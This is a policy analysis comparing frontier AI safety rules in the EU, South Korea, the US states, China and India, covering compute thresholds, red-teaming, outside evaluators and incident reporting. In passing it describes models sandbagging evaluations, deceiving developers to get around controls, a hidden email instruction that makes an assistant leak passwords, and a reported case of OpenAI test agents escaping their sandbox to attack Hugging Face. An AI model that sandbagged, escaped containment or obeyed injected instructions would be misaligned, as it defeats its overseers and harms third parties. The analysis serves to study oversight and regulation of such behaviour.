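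Korean officials called the frontier duties a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). This claim is doubtful because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The Act caps administrative fines at 30 million won (about $20,000), far below the EU's maximum of at least €15 million. The ministry can fine a Korean operator for poor risk management only if the operator disobeys an order to correct the problem or suspend the service. The threat of suspension matters far more to a large developer than the fine.

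Even these powers are mostly unused for now. The International Trade Administration reports a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry generally defers investigations and fines, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The ministry has issued guidelines, including one on advanced AI safety, and opened a help desk. The law's first year therefore provides very little evidence of how the ministry would treat a company that refused to cooperate.

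### One model under six sets of rules

Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose chatbot model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Rules | Test | Is the model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | More powerful than the industry frontier | Compute alone cannot settle it |
| White House, September 2023 | More powerful than the signatory's own best | Depends on the company's earlier models |
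| Executive Order 14110, now revoked | Over 10²⁶ | No |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵, or designation | Yes, unless the company rebuts the presumption |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶, plus two other conditions | No |

The company would owe frontier safety duties under EU law but not under California's or South Korea's. If it had trained the model almost entirely on DNA sequences instead, Biden's order would have applied, because the model is 500 times over the order's biological threshold. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models probably would not apply, because the model would generate neither language nor images.

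Many models fall between the two main thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked about fifteen models in that range and only three above it: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. All three date from 2025, so the tally probably lacks estimates for newer models. But it suggests that a tenfold difference in the threshold determines whether a law covers a handful of models or most of the leading ones.

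### Reach across borders

The AI Act binds any provider on the EU market, whether or not it made a pledge to the US government. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to red-team its models, and it must now evaluate any model with systemic risk that it offers in Europe. xAI did not sign the 2023 pledge but must do the same for Grok 4. South Korea's Act likewise covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, according to Baker Botts.

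A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the market, which gives the regulator a contact within its jurisdiction. According to the summary of Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and cooperates with the AI Office. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and inform the office.

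South Korea requires a representative only from larger foreign operators with no address or office in the country. The International Trade Administration gives three alternative thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of a million Korean users a day. An operator may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order.

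According to The National Law Review, the EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and amendments that delayed other parts of the AI Act did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission can now demand information, examine a model, and restrict or withdraw it from the market. It can even evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says it prefers to hold technical talks with providers first and use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

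A company could try to avoid the Act by keeping its model out of Europe. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models a company never releases publicly.

The AI Act exempts providers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from some duties if the licence is free and open-source and they meet certain transparency conditions. They also do not need a European representative. Both exemptions end once a model poses systemic risk, so the provider of an open version of the 5 × 10²⁵ model would have the same safety duties as the provider of a closed one. Enforcement is harder for open models, however, because the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model but cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

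### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Many critics think training compute is the wrong measure for deciding whom these laws bind. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models could prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill targeted. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models. Common estimates put its training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls South Korea's threshold blunt and argues for oversight based on how systems perform.

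The threshold can also cover too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵, which also raises the question of how long the threshold will remain useful. California and New York added a revenue test of $500 million a year, which spares small developers regardless of how dangerous their models are.

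The best reply is that a developer can calculate compute before training begins, when the regulator needs a measure and there is no model to test. According to a recital in the AI Act, people may understand a model's full abilities only after its release. The EU also uses the compute figure only to determine who must assess their model, and relies on the assessment to establish how dangerous the model is.

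Caroli and Mehta answer Newsom by pointing out that the Commission can designate a small model that turns out to be powerful. That works for a cheap but broadly capable model like R1, but less well for the specialised models Newsom had in mind. To designate a model, the Commission has to find capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a small system that is good only at designing pathogens might not qualify. Biden's separate threshold for biological data dealt with that case more directly, and neither the EU nor South Korea has an equivalent in its frontier rules.

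The Trump administration has since tried measuring capability instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" based on their hacking ability. This measures the danger more directly, but developers cannot work out the result of a secret test in advance. That matters little while the government's review is voluntary, but it would be a serious defect in a law with fines.

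## Red-teaming: from a promise to test to a duty to evaluate and justify

The companies' first promise to the White House was to commit to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". They agreed to build a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" testing regime with help from "independent domain experts", and to pay particular attention to weapons, hacking, tool use, self-copying, and societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

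The companies described safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", which makes their promise to test hard to judge. As long as experts disagree about what good red-teaming involves, a company that tests for a week and one that tests for three months can both plausibly claim to have kept the promise. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the pledges called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing.

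### A short article and a long code

A single clause in Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", or red-teaming. Because providers must document this testing, the regulator can ask for the records. The testing must also aim to identify and mitigate systemic risks, so running tests and filing the results is not enough.

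Until a European standard is ready, a provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. Most of the standardised protocols did not exist when lawmakers wrote the article, so the Code's drafters had to define good testing while the science was still unsettled. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues do this mainly in Measure 3.2 and the three-page Appendix 3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

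Red-teaming is only one of the listed methods. Others include question sets, benchmarks, simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than without it. A signatory could study a particular risk without red-teaming, though the Act would still require adversarial testing of the model.

South Korea's duty to assess risks reaches few models so far, and India's 2026 amendments do not require developers to test models at all.

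### How an evaluation works under the Code

Suppose a signatory wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It first writes scenarios of how this might happen and gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as from scientific papers, past incidents and expert interviews. It uses both to choose its tests. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers have a chance of finding abilities nobody thought to look for.

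The testers then have to draw out everything the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. A model that refuses a question about pathogens may answer it after some retraining, or when someone phrases it differently. It may also detect the test and underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Testers must use techniques that minimise both problems, such as giving the model more computing time and better tools, rewriting prompts and fine-tuning it. At a minimum, they must be as good at elicitation as the people who would misuse the model in the scenario, and they must match the way customers are likely to use it. If the scenario involves a skilled group that could fine-tune the model, testing it through an ordinary chat window is not enough.

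The company must also test its safeguards under attack, to the extent that its case for releasing the model depends on them.

Evaluations must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which the Code breaks down into three requirements:

- **Internal validity** means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test. Signs of it include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and keeping the test questions out of the training data.
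- **External validity** means that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company can support this by documenting how its test differs from the real world.
- **Reproducibility** means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Peer review is one way to show this, and giving the AI Office the test materials is another.

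A test of virology knowledge lacks internal validity if a model scores well on it because the questions were in its training data. Even if the questions were new, an accurate score may be weak evidence of whether the model could help a novice in a laboratory, which is a matter of external validity.

The drafters are more specific about resources. They suggest that testers have a PhD or equivalent experience, have developed a widely used evaluation method, or have three years of relevant work experience. They consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Testers should have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal computations and the version with the fewest safeguards. These standards apply to the full assessment before release. During development, the company also runs lighter checks at points it chooses in advance, such as when training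 reaches a certain amount of compute.

The company then compares the results with risk tiers it defined beforehand. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin for errors in its own tests. This goes well beyond the pledge, in which no company promised to hold a model back. But each company sets its own tiers, so the EU still has no common pass mark, and signatories must instead provide a detailed justification.

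By the time of release, the AI Office should normally have the company's report. It includes every result that matters for understanding the risks and describes how the company ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and what access and resources the testers had. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops the company from choosing flattering examples, but if one transcript in ten showed something worrying, five samples would miss it about 59 per cent of the time. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the company to hand over any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and by letting the AI Office ask for a larger sample. The company must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after release, in case the office wants to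 see it.

### From five areas to four specified risks

The Code changed the pledge's list of dangers. It names four "specified systemic risks", which a signatory must assess for every model with systemic risk.

| Area in the 2023 pledge | Place in the Code |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Specified risk, with nuclear weapons added |
| Hacking | Specified risk, for large-scale and sophisticated attacks |
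| Self-copying | Part of a broader specified risk, loss of control |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | Possible sources of risk |
| Bias and discrimination | Possible source of risk, and an example to consider |
| Absent | Specified risk: harmful manipulation |

The G7 code had already used the word "nuclear". Loss of control covers people becoming unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, whether because it deceives them, seeks power or improves itself. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The G7 code mentioned disinformation, but the White House list had nothing on the subject.

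For any other danger, the signatory makes its own list of risks under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then decides which of these risks are systemic. The examples it must draw on when making the list include discrimination, but if it concludes that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, it does not have to run a full evaluation for it.

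One reason the drafters demoted discrimination is probably that the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can discriminate as badly as a new one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Microsoft made much the same argument against including manipulation, and the drafters kept manipulation in.

When the third draft treated many risks to rights as optional, seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission. They complained that assessing and mitigating such risks had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Civil society groups objected in a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) that outside assessors would look only at the risks the provider had identified,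 so any risk the provider left out would also escape independent scrutiny.

The third draft listed these other risks for "potential consideration", but the final text requires signatories to work through the five headings. Even so, the 2023 pledge gave bias a firmer place in testing than the Code does. The companies said they would ensure that bias received significant attention in their red-teaming, with no preliminary step at which they could rule it out. The EU also regulates bias in other ways, including through the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but those rules apply to particular uses, such as hiring, and mostly bind other companies.

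### From "independent domain experts" to "independent external" evaluators

The pledge's wording, "drawing on independent domain experts", is loose enough to cover paying a virologist for a few days' advice. The pledge does not specify what makes an expert independent or whether the expert has to test the model.

The G7 code then recommended "diverse internal and independent external testing measures". The European Commission's Recital 114 calls for providers to test their models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The change from "and" to "or" makes external testing an alternative to internal testing instead of an addition to it. The shared phrase "independent external testing" suggests that the EU borrowed from the G7 here too. The evidence is thinner than for Recital 110, because the phrase is short and contains no copied mistake, and because the Parliament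 had called for independent experts before either the pledge or the G7 code existed.

The Code's drafters restored the call for both internal and external testing. Their first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", which The Decoder noted was not in the Act. In the final version, "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test the model in addition to the company's own staff.

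The Code defines "independent external" evaluators as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory. They must also be free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer would presumably fail this test, and one that charges a fee for a single job would presumably pass, but the Code does not say where the line falls between them. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security.

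A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two cases.

The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, or know of any difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The reference model has normally been through the full assessment, but one that was on the market before the Code came out can qualify without it if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. In practice this should mostly help smaller and cheaper models, because a developer's new flagship will usually score higher than its old models, so the loophole should be smaller than it looks.

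The other case is when the company looks for suitable evaluators but fails to appoint any. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. It can still release the model without them, but it must count the missing outside tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Either way, it must explain itself to the AI Office.

Outside testing continues after release. Unless the model counts as similarly safe, the signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning these versions produce.

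### The dispute over compulsory outside evaluation

The think tank interface called compulsory outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting process. The most detailed case against it is Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry in Berlin in April 2025, according to an entry in Germany's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

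Microsoft's legal argument is that the "or" in Recital 114 leaves the choice between internal and external testing to the provider. It also argued that the science of evaluation is young, that few outsiders are competent to assess systemic risks, and that nobody has established criteria for deciding whether an outside test is valid. A compulsory rule, in its view, would therefore use scarce safety resources without a clear benefit. Microsoft further objected that the suggested qualifications for testers favour one type of assessor without evidence that this type does better work.

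The technology lobby group CCIA took a similar position. Its policy manager Boniface de Champris told Euronews (2025) that the assessments were "burdensome". *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project blog, added that negotiators had "explicitly rejected" compulsory external assessments when they wrote the Act. It also warned that if the Code required more than the law, signatories would be worse off than non-signatories.

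The legislative history partly supports the industry, because the Parliament's 2023 article included independent experts and the final Article 55 does not. Microsoft has the better argument on the text of the Act alone. But although a recital permits internal testing, the drafters of a voluntary code can still ask for more, and a company that dislikes the Code can try to satisfy the Commission in another way. The drawback is that the company would then have to show that its own testing was adequate without an agreed method to rely on.

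Supporters of outside testing argued mainly that companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own models, and that any one team will miss some risks. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outsiders find a broader range of risks because they are independent and use different methods. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called independent assessment critical and welcomed changes in the third draft that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves. It said testing, monitoring and transparency would cost a small fraction of what a company spends on computing power to train such a model. The think tank interface cited syringes and boilers, which have to pass outside checks in Europe, but the comparison is imperfect because methods for testing AI models are less established than those for testing boilers.

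Microsoft was willing to encourage outside assessment when a model posed more risk than existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess it, and qualified assessors were available. The final Code's two exceptions resemble the first and last of these conditions. The resemblance does not show that Microsoft's paper led to the exceptions, since the third draft already gave special treatment to models derived from safe ones. The drafters did not accept the condition about expertise, so even a company with an excellent internal team needs outside assessors, but Microsoft later signed the Code.

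The shortage of evaluators remains a fair objection. The AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (European Commission). The office cannot easily make up the shortage itself, because its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

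The usefulness of outside evaluators also depends on how much access they get. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, cites METR, an independent evaluator that tested OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited information about the model. The institute therefore wants the Commission to have access to weights and infrastructure when it evaluates models itself. Under the Code, a company's outside evaluators can get similarly deep access, but only "as appropriate", so a company could offer less.

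### China's question banks and pass marks

China's regulators specify the pass mark in their current national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommended one, but it supports the assessment and filing process that the Interim Measures impose on public generative AI services that can influence opinion. It applies to these services regardless of model size.

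The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

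To test for them, assessors build banks of questions and update them at least monthly.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software to check | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
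| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test is meant to catch models that avoid trouble by refusing too many questions. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age and health. In a sample of 300 questions, the model may wrongly refuse at most 15.

A provider can tell from these numbers whether it has passed, but it cannot tell this from the Code. However, passing depends on average performance. The bank needs only 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, so three of those risks can make up as little as 7.5 per cent of the bank. A model could give a bad answer to every question on all three and still expect to pass the 90 per cent test. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is sensible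 training practice but can inflate the score if the same questions appear in the final test. Under the Code, keeping test data out of training is one of the signs of internal validity.

The two systems also test for different risks. None of China's 31 risks is specifically about weapons of mass destruction, hacking or loss of control. Discrimination, which the Code made a secondary concern, takes up nearly a third of the Chinese list. The Chinese standard mostly covers the content a service gives the public, while the Code mostly covers what a model would enable someone to do, or might do by itself, so a model could pass either set of tests and fail the other.

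Nothing in the wording suggests that the Chinese drafters worked from the American pledges. The standard grew out of a technical document that a Chinese standards committee published in February 2024. Companies helped to write it, as they did with the Code. The listed drafting organisations include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard's exact numbers do not guarantee strict enforcement. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the more stringent measures when its AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

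## Vulnerability reporting: from rewarding outsiders to notifying the state

In their fourth promise to the White House, the companies accepted that testing before release never finds every flaw and agreed to reward outsiders who reported the remaining ones to them. The closest foreign duties mostly require the company itself to tell a public authority when its model has been involved in serious harm, and they offer no reward for reporting.

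The pledge left companies considerable discretion. OpenAI had opened a bug bounty in April 2023, three months before the White House announcement, but it excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. It therefore paid for ordinary software bugs but not for unsafe model behaviour, which the pledge specifically mentions. Anthropic went further in August 2024, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous subjects.

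The G7 code of October 2023 falls between rewarding outsiders and notifying the state. It repeats the passage on bounties, but under a heading that covers incidents as well as vulnerabilities, and another of its actions encourages companies to report incidents to governments and others. The Commission had already proposed the EU's reporting duty in April 2021, so that duty was not the next step in this sequence. The proposal gave providers of high-risk AI systems 15 days to report a serious incident.

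The more likely source of this part of the Code is European medical device law. Under a 2017 regulation, a device maker has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. Article 73 of the AI Act uses the same three time limits for high-risk systems, and the Code repeats them for models. So this part of the Code is mostly an older European duty that lawmakers extended to AI, and it happens to overlap partly with the American pledge.

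### A flaw, a near miss and a serious incident

Suppose a researcher finds that a hidden instruction in an email can make an AI assistant send passwords to a stranger. That is a flaw, and a good bounty scheme would pay the researcher for reporting it. If someone tries the same attack on an electricity company and an engineer notices in time, the event is a near miss, which Samwald and colleagues define in the Code as one where a serious incident could have happened but did not. If the attacker gets in and wrecks the system that controls the grid, the event is a serious incident.

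Only a serious incident triggers the EU's duty to file an incident report. The AI Office can still learn of a flaw or a near miss by a slower route. A signatory must update the safety report it files on each model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined, and near misses are a listed example. But the company judges whether that has happened, and it only has to finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time". It could probably know about a bad jailbreak for months before the office did.

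### What a company must report, and when

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
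- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list does not include hacking. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, explains that lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems, which are models built into something people can use for a purpose, and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models themselves.

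In Commitment 9 of the Code, the drafters added cybersecurity breaches and replaced "undue delay" with a number of days.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
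| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the event. Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network on 1 March, and the developer works out on 20 March that its model was probably involved. Its first report is due by 25 March. If it learns on 22 March that a patient died as a result, it has until 1 April to report the death. A reasonable suspicion is enough, so the company cannot wait for proof. It can miss a deadline only in exceptional circumstances.

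The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also sets out what the company has done and what it recommends the authorities do. The company must later add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns it has noticed, such as data on near misses. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If it doesn't yet know something, it must say so in the report.

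Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This rule is meant to make reporting easier, but it falls short of the immunity that aviation regulators have offered to people who report mistakes. Herbosch suggests that the AI Office could also promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

A provider that has not signed the Code has no fixed number of days, only the Act's "without undue delay".

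### Shorter deadlines, narrower triggers

Several other jurisdictions have reporting duties that can apply to AI companies, though some of these rules are about cybersecurity in general.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
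| India's cybersecurity directions of 2022 | Cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems | 6 hours |
| China's vulnerability rules of 2021 | A security flaw in a company's own hardware or software | 2 days |

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of the largest models to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, but the Act itself sets no deadline for reporting them.

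A short reporting deadline achieves little if few events trigger it, even one like New York's 72 hours, which looks stricter than most of the EU's deadlines. The main complaint about California's law is that it has too few triggers. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident cover only events that have already caused physical harm. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would have to report it only if the theft led to death or injury. The category for catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

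The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI doubts that a developer could confidently judge whether it does. It wants California to require reports of observable events, such as a model escaping its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also wants developers to report near misses.

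California also requires less detail in its reports. A developer has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 does not let the state require a follow-up. Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state officials to recommend a wider definition that would cover loss-of-control incidents.

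China's rules are the clearest case of a government wanting to know about flaws before they do harm. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its product must tell the industry ministry within two days. The rules also encourage companies to reward people who find vulnerabilities. They restrict what researchers may publish before a fix is ready, and bar them from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The rules are nearly two years older than the White House pledge, and it is doubtful whether they cover a chatbot's unsafe answers as well as bugs in its software.

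### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has a separate law for insecure products, the Cyber Resilience Act. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from December 2027. Manufacturers must report any vulnerability in their product that they know a malicious actor is exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. They have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the AI Office.

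The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. An AI-powered toy or a coding assistant installed on a computer clearly qualifies. A chatbot used only through a website generally does not, because the Act leaves most online services to other laws. A chatbot's phone app could bring the model behind it within the Act, because processing on the manufacturer's servers counts as part of a product if the product needs it for at least one of its functions. That seems a fair reading, but no court has confirmed it.

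Even when the Act covers a product, it would not cover many of the problems that worry AI safety researchers. An attacker who uses a hidden instruction to steal data from an AI assistant is exploiting a security vulnerability in the ordinary sense, but someone who persuades the same assistant to explain how to grow a pathogen has not compromised the product's security, however dangerous the answer is.

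The Cyber Resilience Act nonetheless comes closer than any other European law to making the fourth pledge compulsory. From December 2027, manufacturers must have a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (telling a manufacturer about a flaw and allowing time for a fix before going public) and a contact address for people who find flaws, though they do not have to pay those people. The Act also lets anyone report a vulnerability or a near miss to the authorities, so an outsider can turn to them if the company ignores a report.

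### What is left for outside researchers

The Code lists "providing bug bounties" as one of eleven examples of how a company might monitor its model after release. Signatories must take the examples into account, but a company could comply without offering a bounty. This is weaker than the pledge, in which the companies said they would set up a reward scheme. Other examples in the Code include anonymous reporting channels and incident reporting forms. Signatories must also help users and other outsiders report serious incidents by telling them about any direct channels to the company or the authorities.

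The Code goes further than the pledge, however, in how it treats testers. A signatory must not take "legal or technical retaliation" against the independent evaluators to whom it gives access after release, either for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's public disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The company chooses these evaluators, so the protection does not cover a student who finds a jailbreak at home with an ordinary account.

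Academics had asked companies for broader commitments. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) argued that companies' terms of service prohibit much of the testing that safety research requires, so researchers risk being sued or losing their accounts. Midjourney, for example, had banned the artist Reid Southen, who showed that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films. The paper proposed that companies voluntarily promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend those researchers' accounts (a technical safe harbour).

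Longpre and colleagues addressed the risk that criminals could pose as researchers. They answered that the legal promise would protect only people who had kept to the rules, and that a university or another independent body could vet applicants for the technical promise. The Code's ban on legal and technical retaliation closely resembles this proposal but covers only evaluators the company has picked. The resemblance doesn't prove that the drafters took the idea from the paper.

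A follow-up paper by Longpre and a larger group of colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a centre to pass reports on to every company affected. The centre matters because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, while a report made through a bounty programme typically reaches only the company that pays the bounty. None of the AI laws covered here requires such a centre. The authorities that receive incident reports could perhaps do part of its job, but LawAI notes that California's law does not authorise officials to share those reports with other developers exposed to the same failure.

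Legal protection for good-faith testers exists mainly in cybersecurity law, and only in some jurisdictions. Belgium has protected ethical hackers since 2023 if they do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find, and Portugal adopted a similar exemption in 2025. In the United States, the Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but this is only a policy and does not stop companies from suing. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for people testing generative AI for bias and other harms. The existing protections were designed for break-ins to computer systems. Someone who tests a chatbot only by asking it questions may not be breaking any hacking law but may still be breaking its terms of service, and the AI Act does not protect them from losing their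 account.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The EU reporting duty had its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that models OpenAI was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. About 1,200 agents were involved, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

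By the Act's definition alone, this was probably not a serious incident. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and Herbosch sees no sign of a sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights. That leaves serious harm to property, but this seems to mean physical objects, and the agents didn't damage any.

The Commission reads the duty more widely. Its guidelines on general-purpose models count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents, and give cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of weights as examples. Herbosch argues that the Commission must have meant attacks by models as well as attacks on them, because a model that copies out its own weights is the attacker. The Code supports this reading, since it requires a report whenever a model's involvement led to such a breach, even indirectly.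 The guidelines and the Code do not bind the courts, but OpenAI had signed the Code, and the Commission is the only body that enforces these rules.

On that wider reading, OpenAI had five days from when it knew or reasonably suspected that its agents were involved. If Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July alerted it, the first report was due by 21 July, or sooner if OpenAI had already found out. If it only made the connection on the day it went public, the deadline was 26 July. OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms.

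Another dispute is whether the Act covered the test at all. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it likely did not. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Küsters calls this gap structural, because the most demanding tests of a model's abilities take place before it goes on the market.

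But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, stresses that Sol has been released in Europe and that OpenAI therefore had to report the incident. The timing complicates this argument, because OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face. Herbosch thinks Sol's involvement was enough to bring the incident within the Act, and that OpenAI then had to include the internal model in its report as well. This is the better view of the July case, but it depends on Sol happening to be involved. If OpenAI had used only the internal model, Küsters's argument would be much harder to answer.

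The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe agents escaping onto the internet very well, even though they would be acting in the real world.

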